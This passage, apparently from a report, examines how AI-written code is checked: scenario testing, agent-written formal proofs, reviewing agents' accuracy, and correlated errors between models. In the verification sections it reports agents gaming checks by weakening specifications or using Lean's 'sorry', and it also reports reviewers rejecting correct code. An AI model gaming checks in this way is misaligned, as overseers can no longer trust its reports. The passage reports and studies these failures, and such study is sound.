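The team instead uses what it calls scenarios, each describing something a user would want to do from start to finish, such as getting a new employee access to a set of services. It often keeps them outside the codebase as held-out tests. To run them, the team built working imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. Agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

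Coding agents built the imitations too. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that behaved like the service. If the agents writing the product and the imitation misread the documentation in the same way, the two programs will match each other but not the real service. As a partial safeguard, the team required the imitations to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the real service.

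StrongDM's team evaluates the scenarios by having a language model judge what happened in each run, instead of using a pass or fail result. Much of the company's software contains AI agents, whose output varies from run to run, so comparing it with a fixed expected answer would often make no sense. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

How useful that score is depends on the judge. Suppose it accepts 95% of good runs and 70% of bad ones, like the invented reader of messages earlier. If 70% of runs are good, measured satisfaction is 87.5%. If 90% are good, it is 92.5%. A 20-point difference in quality would appear as a 5-point difference in the score. StrongDM's judge may be much better than this, since it can look at what the software did instead of relying on an agent's account of it. But McCarthy gives no error rate for the judge.

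McCarthy also does not report any satisfaction scores, or how many defects, reverts or production incidents the process has led to. The team has published some of its work, including a storage system for agents' conversations with about 32,000 lines of code. For its coding agent, Attractor, it released a detailed specification in three text files instead of code, for readers to give to their own agents to build. These releases show that the process can produce substantial software, but they do not show how reliable it is.

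Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the agents, the imitated services and many simulated users. Willison was impressed, particularly by the held-out scenarios, which work like an outside team hired to try to break the product, but still calls security software the last thing you would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. The product manages permissions, and a fault could give someone access they should not have without any legitimate user noticing.

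Willison also has reservations about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

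## Formal proof, and the specification that still has to be right

StrongDM's scenarios, like other tests, cover only the cases somebody runs. A machine-checked proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody thought to try. This approach, called formal verification, used to cost too much for nearly all software. Coding agents have made it much cheaper, but someone still has to state what to prove.

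### Proving that a function sorts

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny specification for a function that sorts whole numbers might begin like this:

```dafny
method Sort(x: seq<int>) returns (y: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |y| ==> y[i] <= y[j]
```

The "ensures" line is a postcondition, a property that must hold whenever the function finishes. Here it requires the output *y* to be in order, with no number larger than one that comes after it. But an empty list has no numbers out of order, so a function that always returns one also meets this specification, and Dafny would correctly accept it.

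Another line rules that function out:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(y) == multiset(x)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats, so the output must now contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the line compared ordinary sets, the function could still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

Insertion sort meets both conditions. It takes the input's numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in the output. The proof shows that at every stage, the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. This claim holds at the start, when the function has taken nothing and the output is empty. If it holds at one stage, putting the next number in its place keeps it true, so it holds at the end, however long the list is. Such a claim is called a loop invariant, and finding the right ones is a large part of proving a program correct.

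### How an agent produces a proof

A verified program consists of a specification, code and a proof, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains. In Dafny, an automatic solver works out much of the proof, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. Verus works the same way for Rust code. Lean, which mathematicians also use, needs more guidance through the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Rocq and Isabelle are similar to Lean.

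An agent can use the checker's error messages the way it uses test failures. If its sorting function dropped repeated numbers, Dafny would report that it could not prove the multiset line, and the agent would know where to look. But a failed proof is harder to interpret than a failed test, because the code may be correct even if the proof is hard to find.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and had them write the code and proofs. They sent the checker's errors back to the model and allowed five attempts on most tasks. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the mix of tasks differed between languages. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, models' success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

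Another benchmark, CLEVER, starts from a description in prose. The model has to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to one that a person wrote, and then write code and prove it correct. The best result in 2025 was one problem solved out of 161. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, which had better tools and more time, solved 59.

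An agent can't pass a proof checker by storing the answers to a few inputs, because the proof has to cover every input. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes agents cheating by weakening the specification, or by using a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof. Lean's "sorry" is one such command. A pipeline can block much of this cheating by locking the specification and searching the proof for these commands.

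### Proofs about real programs

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. As an example of how much work verification has taken, he cites seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a working day for every line of C. He argues that language models are suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones and the model can then try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, and the challenge would move to writing the right specification.

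Agents have since proved properties of much larger programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers had to design the overall approach themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

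In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a company that sells verification. The project began with existing programs that fed generated inputs to the libraries to look for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that agents proved these programs do not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

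These proofs don't show that the libraries give right answers, since a program can avoid crashing by exiting as soon as it starts. They also cover only the ways the starting programs use each library. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that such a program typically calls the library's functions in one fixed sequence, while real software may call them in many others. It argues that the main difficulty has moved from proving something to choosing what to prove.

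### Properties that useless programs share

Agents have proved several properties that would also hold for a program that did nothing useful. One of these comes from lean-zip, a data compression program that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean.

| Property | Useless program that also has it |
|---|---|
| A sorting function's output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| A library never crashes | Exits as soon as it starts |
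| lean-zip: decompressing compressed data restores the original | Leaves the data uncompressed |
| xv6: the screen shows only permitted output | Shows nothing |

Ordinary tests can often fill these gaps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types "echo hello world", xv6 can print only "hello world" or certain error messages. The theorem would hold even if xv6 printed nothing, but anyone can run the command and see the output.

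A proof can also be worthless because its assumptions are impossible or too convenient. *The proof is in the spec*, by Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells formal verification, describes a model that had to translate a false statement into Lean: "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51". The correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and Lean can prove any statement that rests on an impossible assumption.

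Something similar happened in the xv6 project. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished. The final version covers files that persist after a restart.

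Agents on the project had also changed specifications to make proofs easier, sometimes until the specifications required nothing useful. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made this happen less often by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so that agents knew which files not to change. The main theorem also helped, because its proof would fail if the specifications of different parts did not fit together. People therefore had much less to read than 1.6 million lines, but still had to understand the main theorem and its assumptions.

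### What lies outside the proof

Verified code runs on hardware and alongside other software, which may not behave as the proof assumes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having Claude attack lean-zip with more than 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but a 156-byte compressed file could trigger one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. Claude also found a way to crash lean-zip through its unverified archive reader.

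The assumptions about hardware can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on an official model of how RISC-V processors behave and found a bug in it. Their theorem also leaves out some properties users care about, such as whether one program can learn another's secrets.

Even the proof checker can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a fault in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. The fault could make the kernel accept any theorem (Lean, 2026). According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Such faults seem to be rare, and running a second, independent checker reduces the risk. A wrong specification is harder to deal with, because every correct checker will accept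 a valid proof that the code meets it.

### Whether models write faithful specifications

Even specialists often get specifications wrong. Sosso and colleagues had agents examine CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of them. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 problems, the specification used "and" where it should have used "if … then". For example, "the input is positive and the output is correct" is impossible to meet when the input is negative. An error like that makes the proof fail, so someone may notice it, but other errors make a specification so weak that incorrect code can satisfy it. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 proved that its code met 34 of the flawed specifications.

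The agents seemed to write better specifications themselves. The best agent produced a valid one for 98.8% of the problems, though the agents judged which were valid and the researchers checked those judgments less formally. The problems were also short and well known, and their descriptions usually made clear what the function should do.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on a similar set of problems. It used model-written proofs to check whether each specification allowed correct outputs and ruled out wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 of 164 problems. But when Gemini tried to prove that expert-written specifications allowed the correct outputs, it succeeded on only 50. The low score may therefore reflect Gemini's difficulty with proofs more than any failure to understand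 the problems.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested a situation closer to code review. They gave models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was right, and asked for a specification that an automatic checker could compare with the code. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail, but only about a quarter of the wrong programs received one. Many of the others failed the check for unrelated reasons, such as invalid syntax in the specification.

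For an agent-only pipeline, it matters more how often a wrong program passes. The last column applies the results to the earlier invented example, in which 70% of changes are right before any check.

| Model writing the specification | Right programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 79% |

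Passing GPT-5.5's specifications is quite good evidence that a program is correct, but three-quarters of correct programs would fail. The study turned off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. But the programs it tested were written by people for coding contests. If one model wrote both the program and the specification, and misread the task the same way in both, more wrong programs would pass.

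Of GPT-5.5's 33 specifications that let a wrong program through, Wang and colleagues classified 27 as misled by the code, meaning that they copied its mistakes, and six as too weak. In the installment example, an agent that read the faulty function might specify that skipping a month reduces the number of payments by one, because that is what the code does. Giving the model the checker's errors and letting it revise did not reliably help. The model could make a proof succeed by changing the specification to match the faulty code.

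Agents can still find bugs with imperfect specifications, because a failed proof gives someone a specific disagreement between the code and the specification to investigate. GitHub's Lean Squad wrote specifications and proofs for three existing codebases with almost no human help and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot (Syme, 2026, *Lean Squad*). Confirming one of those bugs requires much less trust in the specifications than concluding that no bugs remain.

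### From a wish to a specification

The billing company could have an agent prove that a seven-month plan with the first month skipped has six payments. If the company meant seven, even a flawless proof would guarantee the wrong result for every customer who skips a month.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. It proposes that AI help people turn what they want into specifications a machine can check. For the installment plan, an agent could look for a case where the two readings give different answers and ask the company whether the monthly payment should be 200 or 171.43. Someone at the company could answer that without knowing formal notation.

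The harder problem is that people may not know what they want until they see it. In the Hacker News discussion *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (evakhoury, 2025), a commenter, joegibbs, raised this objection to Kleppmann's prediction. The commenter also doubted that moving the work into specifications would help, because fewer people can read them than can write code. Kleppmann accepts that specifications need expertise and careful thought but expects them to be much easier to write than proofs.

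Software that breaks an unstated rule also rarely fails in a way that automated tools detect, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes. Some requirements are hard to state formally. If the billing company asks for an installment page that "should feel simple", an agent can limit the page to three fields and prove that it never shows more, but customers may still find those fields confusing.

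Tests, comparisons with an old program and proofs all check code against some standard. For a new feature, that standard usually starts as a request in ordinary language, and no program can determine whether the standard matches what people want.

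## What reviewing agents catch and what they miss

A reviewing agent can read a change and look for faults without an expected output or a formal specification. It can look for faults that tests rarely cover, such as a conflict with another part of the program. It can also miss real faults or object to correct code.

### How an agent reviews a change

The reviewing agent gets the diff, the pull request's title and description, and a copy of the repository. A team can add its own instructions. Anthropic suggests that the technical lead write them in a REVIEW.md file, divided into separate passes for the things the organization cares about.

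The agent then explores the repository by running commands, much as a coding agent does. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did during reviews. The agents usually began with the change and its history, then mostly read and searched files, which took up 75% of all turns (a turn is one step of the agent's loop). Running code took up only 8%. In the invoice example, a search for "YYYY" would have found the same mistake in the payment reminders.

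Some products divide the review among several agents. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, in which some agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. These findings appear in the pull request as an overview and as comments on particular lines. According to Anthropic's documentation, the output also includes machine-readable counts, such as two important findings, one nit (a minor point) and no bugs that predate the change.

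### Recall and precision

The installment function from the earlier example has four faults. It crashes on a one-month plan with the first month skipped, loses a cent when a debt doesn't divide evenly, returns 33.33 where the accounting system needs 3333, and calculates six payments where the company wanted seven. Suppose a reviewing agent posts five comments on it. Two describe the crash and the lost cent, and the other three are mistaken.

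Recall is the share of real faults that the agent found, here 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Precision is the share of its comments that describe a real fault, here 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

An agent can often raise its recall by commenting more. If it posted ten comments and also found the problem with the accounting system, its recall would rise to 75% and its precision would fall to 30%. Claude Code users can adjust this trade-off through the review command's effort setting. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) says that the lowest setting shows only the highest-confidence findings and that higher settings add less certain ones.

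Precision is easier to measure than recall, since someone can check each comment. Measuring recall requires a list of all the faults, which nobody has for a real program. Researchers instead use bugs that people found and fixed, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Bugs that people had confirmed

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built the CRBugBench benchmark this way. It has 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 from 98 public repositories and 800 from two very large private ones. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. In the other half, someone reported the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it through the repository's history to the pull request that introduced it.

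The agent sees the repository as it was at the time, with no later history and no internet access, and nobody tells it there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether any of the findings describes the known bug. The main score is the share of tasks in which one of the top five findings describes it. Of 40 bugs the researchers checked by hand, 37 were real and detectable from the available material, so even a perfect reviewer might score somewhat below 100%.

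| Reviewing model | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Opus 5 came out five months after Opus 4.6. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average. Every model did worse on bugs that people found after the merge, which is unsurprising because those bugs had already escaped whatever checks the project had.

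Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 posted 2 to 2.5 findings per review and Opus 5 about six, so Opus 4.6 rarely used all five of its chances. If only the top finding counts, the averages are about 36% for Opus 4.6 and 42% for Opus 5, a gap of 6 points instead of 24. CRBugBench doesn't score the other findings, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms came with the extra bugs.

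The results also allow a rough comparison between human and AI review. Of the 1,000 bugs in the public tasks, human reviewers missed 500, which people found only after the merge. Opus 5 alone would have missed 281, and people and Opus 5 together would have missed 179. Replacing the human reviewers with Opus 5 would therefore let through 102 bugs that people had caught. The researchers chose the even split between bugs found before and after the merge, though they report that the two kinds were about equally common in the data they collected. The comparison may also be unfair to Opus 5, which gets no credit for finding real bugs that no person ever found.

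### Large changes and distant causes

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to isolate the conditions that make a bug harder to catch. When the number of changed lines was one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale, the odds of catching a bug (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) fell by about 41%. An agent that would otherwise catch a bug 72% of the time would then catch it about 60% of the time. Bugs were also harder to catch in changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as code, tests and configuration.

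Whether the bug was visible in the diff mattered even more. An agent with a 50% chance of catching a bug that depends on something outside the diff would have about a 72% chance of catching a comparable bug that shows in the changed lines. In the installment function, the crash and the lost cent are visible in the five lines themselves. The agent would have to open another file to discover that the accounting system expects whole cents, and the number of payments the company wanted may not be written in any file.

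Agents found bug fixes harder to review than new features. If an agent had a 50% chance of catching a bug in a new feature, its chance in a bug fix would be about 34%, perhaps because it focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. These findings are associations and don't prove causation, and the researchers used a language model to label the types of bugs and changes.

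Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. In the private tasks, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks, but this difference explains only a fifth of the performance gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that the private code also requires specialized knowledge that was missing from the models' training data. That data may have included the public projects, and perhaps even some of the fixes, which would make the public scores too high. Most companies' code is private, so the lower scores are probably a better guide for them.

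People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

### Reading without running

Agents that missed a bug had usually opened the file that contained it. Across six leading models, agents opened that file in 95.6% of reviews, commented on it in 80.2%, and described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Opus 5 described it correctly in 75% of reviews.

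Running the code might have settled some of these cases, but even Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. When Opus 5 did run code, it sometimes found bugs that the other models missed. In a task involving yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on nine of them, and reported that the code found the livestream's identifier on only two. In another task, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test project to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

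A reviewer that mostly reads is easier to mislead. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct pattern and checked other parts of the file against it.

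More computing power helped, but some ways of using it worked much better than others. Asking Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its average by 5.8 points and cost about 10% more, though the same instruction didn't raise Opus 5's average. Having several GPT-5.6 Sol agents review the same change added 2.8 points on average at 3.7 times the cost. That is a poor return if the aim is to find more bugs, but products like Anthropic's also use extra agents to remove false findings, and CRBugBench can't measure that benefit because it scores only recall.

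### Searching a whole repository

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the harder job of finding bugs without a pull request to point them to a particular part of the code. The researchers, from the company LogicStar.ai and ETH Zurich, took 20 public repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already there and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

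Agents that had to audit a whole repository in one session found less than 1% of the bugs. Paina and colleagues then divided the files into small groups and gave each of the 740 groups its own session. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, recovering 20.8% of the bugs at a cost of $1,185. Only 6.7% of its 8,285 findings matched one of those bugs, and no model did better than 8.1%.

These precision figures are low mainly because maintainers hadn't fixed most of the valid bugs, not because nine findings in ten were false. A panel of language models judged about 85% of a sample of findings valid, and it had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. A person who graded some of the same findings mostly agreed. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

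The agents also tended to find different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and faulty comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported form of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suspect that people tend to fix what visibly fails when someone uses the program, while agents notice subtle errors in logic, whether or not anyone has run into them.

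GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies, so the gap between 71.9% and 20.8% is not just a difference between models.

| | CRBugBench, public tasks | PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Material to search | one change, typically 189 changed lines | a whole repository, 57,000 lines on average |
| Known bugs | one per task | 123 per repository on average |
| Findings that count | the top five | all of them |
| Recall of GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | 20.8% |

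The main difference is probably the amount of code to search. In CRBugBench, every change contains a known bug, the diff shows the agent where to look, and the description usually explains what the code is for. In PROBE, the agent has to choose which of thousands of functions to examine, and the bugs had remained in working software, some perhaps for years. PROBE's bugs are most like the CRBugBench bugs that people found after the merge. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of those, though at a higher effort setting than in PROBE.

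CRBugBench is the closer match for judging whether a reviewing agent will catch a mistake in a new pull request. PROBE is more relevant to bugs already in the codebase. An agent-only pipeline can't rely on a later audit to find most of the mistakes its reviewers let through.

### Objections to correct code

In an agent-only pipeline, an agent may act on a mistaken review comment that a person could ignore. Jin and Chen (2026) tested how often models object to correct code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gave five models short Python functions, each in a correct and a faulty version, and asked whether the code met its written requirement. The models could not run any code.

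When asked only a yes-or-no question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct functions in the HumanEval problem set and 58.5% in MBPP. It accepted only 2.4% and 6.6% of the faulty ones. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% and 35.9% of the correct functions when asked only a yes-or-no question, but 73.2% and 87.9% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. Asking for a fix seems to have encouraged it to find faults in correct code.

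About half of the explanations for mistaken rejections cited a supposed logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% cited an invented requirement. MBPP's task descriptions are often a single sentence, so some rejections there may reflect real ambiguity. All five models are also more than a year old, and a modern reviewing agent can read the surrounding code and run tests.

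Even so, the figures show that a reviewer's approvals can be quite reliable while its objections are unreliable. Suppose 700 of 1,000 changes are correct, as in the earlier example, and a reviewer has Sonnet 4.5's error rates on MBPP. It would approve about 290 correct changes and 20 wrong ones, so 94% of its approvals would be correct. It would reject about 410 correct changes and 280 wrong ones, so 59% of the changes it rejected would be correct.

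Sending back working code for changes can break it. Imbue (2026) ran its review tool, Vet, on 15 changes that already passed all their tests. Vet raised issues with eight, six of which were requests for more tests. Coding agents then responded to the comments, and one change stopped working because the agent had altered more than the comment called for. Eight changes are far too few to estimate a rate, but the same thing could happen in any pipeline where agents edit code in response to comments.

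Anthropic reports a much lower false-alarm rate for Code Review, a product it sells. According to its March 2026 announcement, Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted Code Review. The tool found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. In one case, the tool flagged that a one-line change would break the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed.

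The true rate of false alarms is probably higher than the reported figure of less than 1%. An engineer who disagrees with a comment may just ignore it without marking it as incorrect, and other data suggest that developers ignore many comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people but between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent. Anthropic gives no figure for recall. The findings work out to at least one per 100 lines in small changes and at most 0.75 per 100 lines in large ones. Large changes may have fewer bugs per line, but the pattern also fits the evidence from CRBugBench that agents miss more bugs in large changes.

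Chowdhury and colleagues studied public pull requests by coding agents in the AIDev dataset. Among those with comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. In 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests with only agent comments, at most 30% of the comments addressed issues such as crashes, security or maintainability. The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment.

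The data don't establish this. A pull request may get no human comments because nobody cares about it, in which case it would be more likely to fail whatever the agents wrote. The researchers identified useful comments by keyword, so a precise comment without the right words may have counted as noise. They also measured noise only in abandoned pull requests, and the merged ones could have had just as much.

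### When to stop

A review loop between two agents can continue indefinitely if each round of edits gives the reviewer something new to object to. This happened to the Claude Code pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a commentary on Wang's post, reports that the team now has the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. paddo, a developer who blogs about coding agents, sets no such limit. One of paddo's own pull requests went through repeated rounds of review, and each found more bugs in the handling of refunds. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's fixes.

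Another cause is that a reviewer can review code outside the change. InfoQ's summary of the Anthropic post mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Such a review might never finish, given the thousands of mostly valid findings in *PROBE*.

An invented example shows why "no more comments" is a poor stopping rule. Suppose a change starts with four bugs. In each round, the reviewer finds half of the remaining bugs and raises two false alarms. The coding agent edits the code in response to every comment, and one edit in ten creates a new bug. The table gives the averages.

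| Round | Real bugs found | False alarms | Bugs left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The first three rounds remove three of the four bugs. By the tenth round, the code has almost stopped improving because the edits add bugs about as fast as the reviewer finds them. The reviewer still posts at least two comments per round, however. Real reviews would probably level off sooner and leave more bugs, since an agent that misreads a bug once may miss it every time.

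The right limit depends on the error rates, so three rounds won't suit every team. A team could stop when no important findings remain, even if the reviewer still has nits or complaints about older code. Anthropic's counts by severity make that easy to automate. *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, from the security software company Contrast Security, also recommends stopping when reviewers deadlock. In the company's experiment, the reviewing agents all saw the same security problem but still disagreed about how to fix it after three rounds and about half an hour. In an agent-only pipeline, a deadlocked change then has to wait for a person or be dropped.

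Limiting the number of review rounds saves time but doesn't help the coding agent judge which comments are right. According to Osmani, Claude Code's command for following up on pull requests checks comments from other bots against the code and fixes only the review findings it judges valid. That is still one model's opinion against another's. Jin and Chen propose running tests, including new ones based on the requirement, on both the original code and the reviewer's suggested fix. A reviewer that claims the installment function crashes on a one-month plan can supply a test that should make it crash. If the test runs without an error, the coding agent has a good reason to leave the code alone.

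## Whether a second model is an independent check

A team that doesn't want to rely on one reviewing agent can add another, but the second agent helps less if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss 30% of the faults that get past the first, so 9% of all faults will get past both. But if both take "YYYY" to mean the ordinary year, both will approve the faulty invoice date. Each mistake they share in this way increases the number of faults that get past both.

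Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, more than twice the 9% for independent reviewers. With ρ at 1 it is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

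A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. In 84% of the AI-reviewed pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted, the same product wrote and reviewed the change.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This should make the system highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Knight and Leveson then ran the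 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180.

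Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistakes. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

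The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent products in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

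Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a single bad program is the easiest problem for voting to correct. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

### Mistakes that different models share

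In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. If this holds for code review, two leading models may be more alike as reviewers than one would expect of models from different companies.

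The evidence from code is less clear on that point. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 contest problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. But the studies measured different things, because Kim and colleagues counted only matching wrong answers, and two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.

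Even so, the programs were far from independent. Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote. Programs from a mixture of models gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, while programs from one model gave only 24%. Varying the prompt, for instance by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. The failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

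### Two reviews of the same work

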